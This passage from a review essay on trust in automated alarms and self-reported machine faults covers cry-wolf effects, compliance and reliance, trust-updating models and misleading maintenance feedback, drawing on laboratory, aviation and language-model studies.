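At 0.9, many participants accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but at 0.1, hardly any accepted a 10% risk of letting a bad one through, even though either error lost them two points. The chemical-plant story may have made missing a bad container feel more dangerous. Manzey and colleagues also suggest a more general bias: people mind an error less if they made it by following the machine than by ignoring it. Their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

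People made more correct decisions about the less trustworthy alarms because they checked those and accepted more of the others without checking. They were correct on 98% of alarms at 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but on only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9.

Checking reduced the work participants did on the other task. In the three groups with positive predictive values of 0.5 or below, they completed about 61 orders per block, against about 75 in the same three groups of the first experiment. The paper calls this "over-checking", but its figures suggest that the term is fair only at the lowest value, 0.1. The 14 lost orders were worth about 21 points. At 0.1, the alarm system gave about 42 alarms per block, and getting 98% of them right, rather than the 90% that a person would get by ignoring them all, was worth only about 13 points. At 0.3, the same comparison gives a gain of about 47 points, well above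 the 21 points lost. (This calculation is rough because it compares different people and uses one average loss for all three groups.) If misses had been worse than false alarms, as they usually are, checking could have been worthwhile at 0.1 too.

Checks may also disrupt other work, besides taking time. Colcombe's (2006) dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, is about cockpit displays that warn of nearby aircraft. It points out that even a pilot who only verifies an alert has to interrupt another task and then work out where they left off. In Colcombe's four experiments, aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory.

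One possible remedy is a likelihood alarm, which indicates how probable the danger is instead of just going on or off. Manzey and colleagues recommend it for operators who have no other source of information, and cite evidence that it improves their decisions. Colcombe found that frequent alerts still hurt performance on other tasks when likelihood alarms were used. These findings are compatible because an alert can interrupt other work even if it helps the operator make a better decision about the danger.

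### Longer checks and busier people

The third experiment tested whether people would give up on long checks. Its 60 participants had to inspect both temperature and pressure, so a full check took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often than people in the second experiment, but checking was still the most common response from 0.1 to 0.7, and only three participants ignored more than 80% of alarms.

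Being busier had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 participants had a third task, in which they opened and closed valves in a set order to replace coolant. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. People in the 0.1 group again ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. People in the 0.7 group mostly answered without checking. The table shows the most common response to an alarm in each experiment.

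| Positive predictive value | No check possible | Check of about 8 seconds | Check of about 14 seconds | Check available, plus a third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 0.3 | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.5 | Evenly split | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.7 | Answer | Check | Check | Answer |
| 0.9 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |

The extra work made people more selective about checking, which was probably an improvement given the points available. But the kind of error still mattered to them. They checked far more often at 0.3 than at 0.7, although an unchecked guess had a 30% chance of being wrong at both.

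Workload mattered much more than the length of the check, which is a little surprising because both take time away from other tasks. Perhaps people judge a check more by what else needs doing than by how long it takes. The four experiments used separate groups of people, and pay differed between the first and the rest, so comparisons between experiments are less secure than comparisons within each one. But Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Bliss and Dunn (2000) in which a heavier workload also strengthened the cry-wolf effect. They also cite a 2003 review by Bliss of several of his own studies, in which no more than 12% of participants responded in the extreme when they could check alarms, against up to 52% when they could not.

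For a maintenance department, this suggests that having a test available may not be enough to stop technicians ignoring a monitor. They also need time to run the test. On a busy shift, they could start ignoring monitors again, starting with those that have the worst records.

### When the check can miss a real fault

The check in these experiments was always right, so a participant who looked at the heat image knew whether the container was bad. A technician who tests a unit with an intermittent fault cannot be nearly as sure. None of the four experiments shows what people do with a check that can miss a fault, and Manzey and colleagues leave open how accurate a check must be to have the effects they found.

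In the experiment, a check took eight seconds and gave a certain answer. People might check less often if those eight seconds gave them only a hint. Or they might check just as often and treat every result that shows no fault as conclusive, which could be worse than having no check at all.

The workshop bench in the earlier example misses 60% of intermittent faults and passes 98% of healthy units. If 70 of 100 reports are true, a technician who tests every unit and believes every result will find 28 of the 70 real faults and correctly clear about 29 of the 30 healthy units, so about 57 of the 100 decisions will be right. A technician who has no bench and acts on every report will be right 70 times. If only ten of the 100 reports are true, the bench helps slightly. A technician who believes it will be right about 92 times, compared with 90 for one who ignores every report, but will still return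 six of the ten faulty units to service.

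## Do false reports also make people doubt the machine when it reports nothing?

In the laboratory, false reports often seem to make people doubt the machine's silence too. In several experiments, people who had seen many false alarms also kept a closer watch while the machine was silent, even when silence almost always meant that nothing was wrong. It is less clear that doubt was the reason. Most of these alarms warned of something outside the machine, but three of the experiments used alerts about failures in a simulated drone's own systems, which are closer to self-reported faults.

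### Should false alarms affect reliance at all?

Meyer, who separated compliance from reliance, argued that they should depend on different things. One of Meyer's examples was a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. When the light is on, the pilot needs to know how often it is right (its positive predictive value). When it is off, the pilot needs to know how often the carburettor is clear (the negative predictive value). On this view, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. The rival view agrees about misses but holds that false alarms reduce both.

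More false reports can make a machine's silence less reliable, even if it misses no more faults. The monitor in the first section's table was silent in 580 of 1,000 cases, and 10 of those (1.7%) had a fault. If it wrongly flagged 80% of healthy cases instead of 40%, it would be silent in only 200 cases, and the same 10 misses would be 5% of them. It would then be sensible to watch more closely when the monitor is silent. To show that doubt spreads without good reason, an experiment has to add false alarms while keeping silence equally accurate.

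### Experiments with drones and gauges

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments in which 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an automated aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance (responding to an alarm) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm) were relatively independent.

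Dixon and Wickens described these results differently in a 2006 paper with McCarley, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They wrote that false alarms had appeared to affect both responses, but that the measures were too insensitive to establish it. So the drone experiments give some support to each side.

Another hint comes from *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), which tracked where 39 student pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone that had ten system failures. One group had no diagnostic aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth group's aid missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect more of.

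Pilots with no aid spent 13% of their viewing time on the gauges that showed the health of the drone's systems. The share was about 6% with the perfect aid, 19% with the miss-prone aid, and 11% with the aid prone to false alarms, which therefore saved pilots hardly any watching. During busy periods, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid also took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about four seconds in the other two aided groups.

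Wickens and colleagues suggested that false alarms made pilots distrust the system in general, and so suspect that it needed more monitoring. That goes a little beyond the data. The aid missed one failure in ten, so some watching was justified, and the paper gives no significance test for the difference between 6% and 11%. Pilots with this aid also spent almost as much time on the target display as those with the perfect aid (56% against 59%).

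Dixon and colleagues then ran a stronger test, published in 2007. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target and also monitor a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a button if the gauge's value left a permitted range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. The researchers again told them which kind of error the aid would make.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Tracking error before any alarm or failure | Time to respond after a true alarm |
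|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 98 | 0.91 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 131 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 243 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 182 | 0.37 s |

(The time for the group with no aid is for the same trials, without an alarm. The first two tracking figures may have swapped places in the paper, because its text describes tracking as somewhat better with the perfect aid.)

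The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet they tracked much worse than users of the perfect aid even before any alarm. Misses did not reduce compliance, as people with the miss-prone aid answered its alarms as quickly as people with the perfect one.

However, when the aid correctly reported nothing, participants still openly agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid. But their performance on the other task suffered.

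Something other than doubt about the aid's silence could explain that effect. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. People who expect an alarm nine times in ten, and know that nearly half the alarms are false, have good reason to study the gauge before the alarm sounds. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation and replied that people who had prepared should have answered faster, whereas these participants were slow. But they might have been even slower without preparing. Dixon and colleagues also suggest that so many alarms may simply have been distracting. The experiment shows that false alarms can change what people do while the aid is silent, but it does not establish whether doubt causes the change.

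One result suggests the opposite. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while an aid warned of conflicts with nearby aircraft. When they made the aid more prone to false alarms, compliance fell but tracking improved. (Colcombe's dissertation, mentioned in the previous section, reported worse tracking with more false alarms.) The change in the aid may explain the improvement. In the version with simple on-off alerts, the share of true alerts fell only from 78% to 72%, while the share of correct silences rose from 71% to 82%. Pilots therefore had more reason to rely on silence, which may have outweighed any damage from the extra false alarms.

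### Are false alarms just easier to notice?

In Rice (2009), participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. In the related paper *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Rice and Hunt (2009) compared four models of how people respond to such aids and concluded that only one with several trust processes fitted the results. That rules out a single level of trust that changes with every error, but it does not show that the processes are independent.

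If false alarms do more general damage than misses, the obvious reason is that they are easier to notice. An operator who checks a false alarm discovers the error straight away, but may not notice a miss until much later, if ever. Rice and McCarley (2011) found some support for this explanation, since the difference shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages.

Wiczorek, Meyer and a colleague tested this more carefully in an earlier experiment, reported in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures of nine digits. Before each picture, a red light indicated that the 3 was present or a green light indicated that it was absent. For two groups the green light was right 90% of the time, while the red light was right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Everybody also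 did the task without lights, so the researchers could measure how far each light shifted a person's decisions.

Misses were as visible as false alarms in this design, because the green light was as conspicuous as the red one and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. When the red light was right 95% of the time, people relied on the green light, and it saved them 0.94 seconds. When the red light was right only 75% of the time, the green light had no significant effect on their decisions and saved them 0.42 seconds. The green light was equally accurate in both groups, and the aid with more false alarms missed slightly fewer targets, about 8% against 11%. In the other two groups, the red light was right 90% of the time and the green light was right either 95% or 75% of the time. The accuracy of the green light made no detectable difference to compliance in those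 groups.

This is the best evidence that false alarms can reduce reliance without good reason. It also counts against the simplest version of the idea that false alarms are just easier to notice, although people may have paid more attention to red lights anyway. With about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have failed to detect a small effect of misses on compliance. The result may also not apply to a silent built-in test, which shows nothing when all is well and so, unlike a green light, gives people no repeated message to accept or doubt.

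Another explanation is that people are especially afraid of missing something, so any sign of unreliability, whether a false alarm or a miss, makes them watch more closely. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that compliance fell by about 25% when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell by a similar amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%.

Wiczorek and Meyer tested the role of risk with 72 students, who could give up two points to look at a picture again. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten. The researchers told some students that they were screening for cancer and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. In the cancer version, people whose aid gave many false alarms often re-checked both its "target" and its "no target" messages. In the tissue version, people with the same aid re-checked much less. Even when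 an aid's two messages were equally accurate, people re-checked "no target" more often than "target". Wiczorek and Meyer took this as evidence that people fear missing a target, but cautioned that the study does not settle the matter. The pattern also appeared in the tissue version, where neither answer was supposed to be more dangerous.

### Fighter pilots and air traffic controllers

Cafarelli and Hansman (2010), in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, reported an experiment from the late 1990s with US Air Force pilots in a realistic F-16 simulator. The pilots flew combat and non-combat missions with a missile-warning sensor that had two levels of automation and three false-alarm rates.

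As false alarms increased, pilots trusted the sensor less, preferred the lower level of automation and took longer to react to warnings, though this slowing was less marked at higher false-alarm rates. More missiles also hit their aircraft. But even pilots who expressed little trust preferred to keep some automation rather than switch it off. Cafarelli and Hansman attributed this to the difficulty and danger of the task, since a poor warning may still be much better than none.

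These results show that false alarms can change how people want to use a whole system, not just how they respond to a single alert. They don't show that pilots doubted the sensor when it reported nothing. A pilot might choose less automation just to avoid unnecessary reactions, while still assuming that the sensor would detect a real missile. That choice could reduce the pilot's chance of survival, since the higher level of automation improved survival in the scenarios they flew.

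Controllers in West Africa had an alarm that was almost never right. Diack, Blundell and Li, in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, a 2024 study from Cranfield University, examined 315 alerts that warned of two aircraft getting too close. The alerts came from 11 months of traffic in 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed them and found only two that were valid, so 99.4% were false. (The paper prints 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in others, but its own counts give 99.4%.)

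Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. About 73% felt the false alerts increased their workload, and 38% felt they had a poorer grasp of the traffic as a result. Nineteen said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply suppressed the alerts because there were so many.

No incident occurred, possibly because the controllers had other accurate tools that predicted conflicts earlier. If so, they had learned to discount one alarm while still using the rest of the system. But the survey did not measure trust in the alarm or in the rest of the system, so this is only a plausible reading.

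American air traffic controllers showed even less sign of being affected by false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar data around 497 conflict alerts, 47% of them false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true ones, so there was no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves. False alerts could therefore do little to reduce how much they relied on the absence of an alert.

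### Does it help to know why the alarms are false?

Most of the false alerts in the West African system had a clear technical cause. The system combined radar with positions that aircraft broadcast themselves. When it failed to match the two, one aircraft appeared as two in almost the same place, and the system warned that they would collide. This caused 258 of the false alerts. Diack and colleagues attributed the other 55 largely to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace, and noted that controllers knew about this problem.

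A quarter of the controllers surveyed suppressed the alerts even though they knew a cause of the false ones. Whether knowing a cause protects trust is still unknown, because the study had no comparison group whose false alerts were unexplained, and nobody asked the controllers how far they trusted the system.

Knowing the cause of false alarms should help most when people can recognise it in a particular alarm. A controller who sees two labels on one aircraft can dismiss that alert and still take the next one seriously. If people know only that most alerts come from a tracking error, they may suppress every alert, including the two in 315 that were valid.

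### What do these measures say about suspicion?

Suspicion here means the belief that a machine may be wrong in general or may mislead. It is broader than a low opinion of one kind of message. A mechanic can expect most of a monitor's reports to be false without suspecting anything else the machine does.

Low compliance is therefore poor evidence of suspicion. Low reliance is somewhat better evidence, because it may mean that people have come to doubt messages that were still accurate. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may come to see an aid as error-prone in general, without distinguishing between false alarms and misses. But people could also rely on the aid less because they are preparing for the next alarm, are distracted or fear a miss. In the experiment with red and green lights, false alarms changed people's decisions and speed but not their confidence in their answers, which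 is evidence against a strong conscious suspicion.

It may also matter whether people think they are making a choice. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) propose that trust explains how people respond only when they face an obvious choice and some risk. An alarm forces people to choose, but they usually don't have to when the machine is silent, so they may look at a gauge occasionally out of habit, without any opinion of the machine.

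A better test is whether doubt spreads to another part of the system. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 participants do a tracking task while monitoring two gauges, whose aids differed in reliability. If people judge each aid on its own record, a bad one should not affect how they treat a good one. The data suggested that participants did not evaluate the two aids separately. This looks more like suspicion than any result about a single alarm does, though people might also judge two aids together because keeping track of each takes effort.

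None of these studies tested the second half of the definition, the belief that a machine may mislead. Their alarms were wrong because a sensor or a threshold was imperfect, and participants had no reason to think they were being deceived. Researchers could use questionnaires to measure this belief directly. A widely used one by Jian and colleagues (2000) measures distrust as well as trust. Later work found that the two were distinct factors, so a trust score alone may miss suspicion.

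### Why doubt might spread further when a machine reports on itself

An unconfirmed report of a machine's own fault may mean that its monitor is defective, whereas a false collision warning may mean only that two aircraft looked closer than they were. If the monitor is defective, people also have less reason to trust it when it reports nothing.

The monitor from the first section's table shows how much less. While it works, its silence leaves a 1.7% chance of a fault. Suppose that after an unconfirmed report there is a 30% chance that the monitor is broken, in which case its reports have nothing to do with whether a fault exists. Suppose also that a broken monitor is silent as often as a working one. Silence from a broken monitor would leave the chance of a fault at the base rate, 5%. Overall, silence would then leave a chance of

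0.7 × 1.7% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.7%

So some loss of reliance is reasonable here. The laboratory aids had fixed error rates, and participants had no reason to think one had broken down halfway through.

False reports could also make people doubt the machine's other functions. If the monitor shares a processor, power supply or wiring with the rest of the machine, a defect in those parts could affect much more than fault reports, which makes it harder to justify trusting the other functions. In *2001*, after one disputed report, the astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL, which also runs the ship.

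People also have fewer ways to settle doubts about a machine's reports on its own condition. A controller can look at the radar picture, and the student pilots could read the drone's accurate gauges. But a driver whose car reports a sensor fault usually cannot inspect the sensor, and may know about its condition only from the car.

All of this is inference from how such machines work. The drone experiments came closest to testing it, but they did not compare alerts about the drone with alerts about outside events. A direct test would give two groups the same number of false alarms, about the machine for one group and about its surroundings for the other, and measure how often each group checked functions the alarms did not cover.

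## How do track record and feedback move trust?

Trust in a machine tends to fall sharply when people see it fail and to recover in smaller steps when it works, but only if people find out whether the machine was right. In experiments with language models, people who got no feedback followed a model that had been wrong every time about as readily as one that had been right every time. When a check doesn't confirm a fault report, people get only partial feedback, because the check may itself be wrong. Nearly all the evidence comes from machines that did a job badly or gave bad advice, not from machines that reported their own faults.

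### Faults in simulated plants

Lee and Moray (1992) were among the first to follow trust over time. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control automatically or by hand. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) summarise the results in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Across the 60 trials, trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and dropped a lot when it failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as depending on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a pump fault had occurred, so in their model a fault continues to affect trust after the pump is working again.

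These faults were in the machine itself, so they are closer to self-reported faults than collision warnings are. But the pump did not report anything, and participants noticed the faults from how the plant behaved.

Research on such plants also found that people can learn to work with a consistent fault. If a pump always delivers slightly less than its setting, for example, the operator can turn it up to compensate. A fault that comes and goes is much harder to correct for. Similarly, a crew might cope well with a monitor that gives a false report every cold morning, but badly with one that gives half as many false reports at random.

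Trust also affects how much of a machine's performance people see. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray found that operators of a simulated plant used automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it, so the most trusting operators were probably the least likely to notice an error.

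This result needs some caution. FORRT's catalogue of replication studies lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's work, from 2021, and records it as failed. Operators in the replication mostly used automatic control, unlike those in the original.

### How much does one success or failure matter?

Yang and colleagues showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested them with 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen. For each pair, participants chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. Because there were only two pictures, they also learned whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

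| Aid's recommendation | Person's first choice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |

Failures lowered trust by two to four times as many points as successes raised it. The changes also depended on more than the aid's accuracy. When people had first chosen correctly, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and got the answer wrong, but by only 3.7 if they ignored it and got the answer right, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, judging a decision by how things turned out. They found no significant outcome bias after correct recommendations.

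Participants also judged the aid against their own performance, a contrast effect. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's wrong first choice, but by 1.2 when the first choice had already been right. Wrong recommendations seemed to lower trust more when the participant's first choice had been right (5.0 points against 4.2), but this difference was only marginally significant.

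Both effects could plausibly distort trust in fault reports. A false report may reduce trust in a monitor more if it cancels a flight than if it comes during overnight maintenance. A technician whose own test finds nothing may also feel, like the participant who chose correctly without help, that the machine made a mistake that a person avoided. That feeling could be mistaken if the fault is intermittent and was absent during the test.

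Even someone who only kept a fair tally of a machine's results would lower their trust more after a failure than they raised it after a success, so these figures don't necessarily show that people overreact to failure. Suppose a machine has been right in eight of ten cases. One more success raises its score from 80% to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 73%. The failure moves the score four times as far because a high score has more room to fall than to rise. In the table, the average loss is about 2.7 times the average gain, which is the ratio a fair tally would give at a score of 73%, well within the range of trust that participants reported. A fair tally may not explain everything, though, because it should also lose more points per failure when the machine has a better record, and Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the changes.

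### A model of trust updating

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the idea of a tally into a formal model. A person has two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and the model predicts trust as

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds an amount *w*ₛ to α, and each failure adds *w*_f to β. If the two amounts are equal, the person weighs successes and failures equally. If *w*_f is larger, failures get more weight.

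The starting totals and the two weights differ between people. Guo and Yang estimated them from 39 participants who worked with simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. For most people the weight for failures was larger, which is better evidence of overreaction than the raw sizes of gains and losses. The model predicted trust more accurately than two earlier ones, including one based on Lee and Moray's work. It did not fit some people whose trust swung up and down, or four who reported very low trust almost throughout.

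To illustrate the model, Guo and Yang use a weight of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Suppose a technician starts with α = 150 and β = 50, so trust is 75%. The machine then reports five faults. The third report is correct, but the fault is intermittent and the workshop's check misses it.

| Report | Result of the check | Trust if every clean check counts as a failure | Trust if the technician learns that report 3 was right |
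|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault found | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | Nothing found | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | Nothing found | 53% | 66% |
| 4 | Fault found | 56% | 68% |
| 5 | Fault found | 58% | 70% |

One misclassified report leaves trust 12 points lower at the end, even after two more confirmed faults.

If a machine is right a fixed share *r* of the time, trust in the model eventually settles at

*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

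With a weight of 20 for each correct answer and 50 for each error, the model predicts trust of 48% in a machine that is right 70% of the time and 78% in one that is right 90% of the time. In the picture experiment, average trust after 40 trials was 57% of the scale for the 70% aid and 82% for the 90% aid. Each figure lies between the model's prediction and the aid's actual accuracy, though a trust rating is not strictly a probability.

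In the formula, trust also depends on which events people count. About 9.5% of the reports from the monitor in the first section's table were true. With the same weights, someone who counted only reports would end up with trust of about 4%. Someone who also counted each correct silence as a success and each miss as a failure would end up at about 38%, because the monitor is right in 610 of 1,000 cases. People seldom notice a correct silence, so their actual trust may be closer to 4%.

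A long record makes trust slow to change. For the technician in the table, a failure at the start would lower trust from 75% to 60%. After 50 successes, a first failure would lower it only from 96% to 92%. This is sensible if the machine's reliability is constant, as it is in the model. But a monitor can break, and then its good record no longer reflects how reliable it is, so people may go on believing false reports for some time.

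People may also learn more slowly than they should. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. It was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial and estimated the chance that the system would get the next one right. Before each task, they also estimated how much one correct or incorrect answer would change their minds. Biswas and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how fast a Bayesian would update. Participants' actual beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as a Bayesian's would have.

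Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Some carry-over seems reasonable when one system does both tasks, although Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response. Carry-over means a machine's record at its main job could affect how people receive its fault reports, and its record at reporting faults could affect how people judge its main work.

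### Explaining why a machine might err

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was there. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who got this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more.

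Explaining why the aid might make mistakes raised trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. This is unsurprising, since knowing why a machine makes mistakes does not mean it makes fewer of them.

Unconfirmed reports are especially prone to this problem because a plausible explanation is nearly always available. When a check finds no fault, a technician can almost always say that the bench test could not recreate the cold or vibration present when the machine made the report. That may be true, and it may rightly keep people trusting a good monitor, but it would keep them trusting a broken one just as much.

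### Trust without feedback

In all the experiments so far in this section, people could see or find out how the machine had performed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they cannot. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, one at a time, and could change their answers after each conversation. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, and in the fifth it always disagreed.

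The third experiment is the most informative because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The model argued for the correct answer in all four opening conversations with some students and for the wrong answer in all four with others. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line message with the model's answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.

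| The model's record and format | Feedback after each question | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Right four times, one-line message | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times, one-line message | 6% | 16% |

When people received feedback, the model's record made a large difference to how often they followed it. Without feedback, people followed the consistently wrong model slightly more often than the consistently right one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The record also made no detectable difference to people who saw only the one-line messages without feedback.

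The model was wrong in the fifth conversation, and 67% of the people who had learned to trust it gave up a correct answer they had felt very sure of. Feedback had accurately shown them the model's record, but they couldn't tell from that record whether this particular answer was right.

In the first two experiments, each with about 125 students, the fifth question was one that participants felt unsure about, and the model answered it correctly about half the time. With feedback, people adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had been right in every earlier conversation, 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. So even when feedback showed four wrong answers in a row, most people still followed the model on a question they were unsure about.

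People noticed some of the errors even without feedback. In the third experiment's opening conversations, participants who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting the false arguments did not make them more sceptical of the model later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. A mechanic who privately doubts several fault reports may likewise not conclude that the machine is unreliable if nobody establishes whether the reports were true.

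People's ratings also did not match their behaviour. In the first experiment, they rated their likelihood of following the consistently wrong model's advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7, though 61% had just followed it. They had learned that the model was unreliable but could not tell why it was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to argue for false answers. This finding concerns the belief that a machine may mislead, which the alarm studies did not test.

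Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In a fourth experiment, which gave feedback and used a newer model, people who initially disagreed with the model in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time. This figure was 55% after a mixed record and 90% after four conversations in which the model was correct, but the rise from 83% to 90% was not significant. An exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often the model was right did show a rise, so a good record may still increase trust.

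These results may not apply to fault reports. The participants were mostly students, earned nothing for correct answers, and had only five short conversations with the model. The model was trying to persuade them about physics or probability, not reporting on its own condition. People may also start with much less trust in a warning light than in a fluent argument. The finding that probably transfers best is that a track record has little effect on people who never learn what it is.

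### What does maintenance feedback teach?

Outside the laboratory, feedback on a fault report is rarely prompt and certain. Jones and colleagues point out that it may be missing, late or hard to interpret. The rest of this section uses Guo and Yang's model of how people update trust, along with some arithmetic, to infer how each problem would affect trust. These inferences are not experimental results.

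Without feedback, the totals in the model do not change, so trust stays where it started. If one crew begins by believing its monitor and another begins by dismissing an identical one, they could still disagree after years of use.

Late feedback causes a different problem because a clean check usually arrives first. Suppose the technician who starts at 75% counts a clean check as a failure, which lowers trust to 60%. Weeks later the unit fails in flight, showing that the report was right. If the technician adds a success but does not cancel the earlier failure, trust rises only to 63%. If the technician had known the truth at the start, trust would have risen to 77%. Often the technician never hears about the later failure, or somebody treats it as a new fault.

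Feedback can also depend on what people do. A technician who ignores a report usually learns nothing if it was false, and may learn that it was true only if the unit fails badly enough. Suppose a monitor's reports are true 80% of the time, so trust in it would settle at 62% if the technician followed up every report. One technician in 25 will get two false reports first, and that technician's trust will fall from 75% to 50%. If the technician follows up reports only when trust is above 50%, they will then stop and get little further evidence that the monitor is usually right. A technician who trusts the monitor too much, by contrast, will keep following up reports and getting evidence that could correct the mistake.

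For false reports, distrust is likely to last longer than overtrust. The opposite may hold for automatic control, where Muir and Moray found that operators who trusted the automation monitored it less and so had fewer chances to see errors. Occasionally investigating a report it doubts would help a maintenance department find out whether its distrust is still justified.

Which cases people see can affect their trust, even when they follow up every one. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (*In Automation We Trust*, 2020) asked people to help train a simulated image classifier by reviewing 25 of its labels. People who saw only images it had labelled with high confidence later changed fewer of its labels and trusted it more than people who saw other selections. Similarly, a technician who receives only the units that a colleague could not diagnose might form an unfairly low opinion of a monitor.

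The most serious problem may be feedback that is prompt, regular and wrong. Many workshops have only two possible results, fault found or no fault found, and it is easy to read the second as a false alarm. Take the earlier case of 100 reports, 70 of them true, and a bench that catches 40% of intermittent faults and wrongly fails 2% of healthy units:

| | Bench finds a fault | Bench finds nothing | Total |
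|---|---|---|---|
| Report true | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Report false | 0.6 | 29.4 | 30 |
| Total | 28.6 | 71.4 | 100 |

A technician who counts every clean check as a false alarm will conclude that about 29% of the reports are true, when the real figure is 70%. Most of these clean checks, 42 out of about 71, would follow correct reports of real faults. In Guo and Yang's model, with the same weights as before, trust would settle at about 14% instead of 48%. More experience would not correct the error, because each new clean check would make the technician more certain of the wrong figure.

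Even a perfect monitor would look poor. If every report were true, the bench would still confirm only 40% of them. In general, the share of reports that the bench confirms is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*e*

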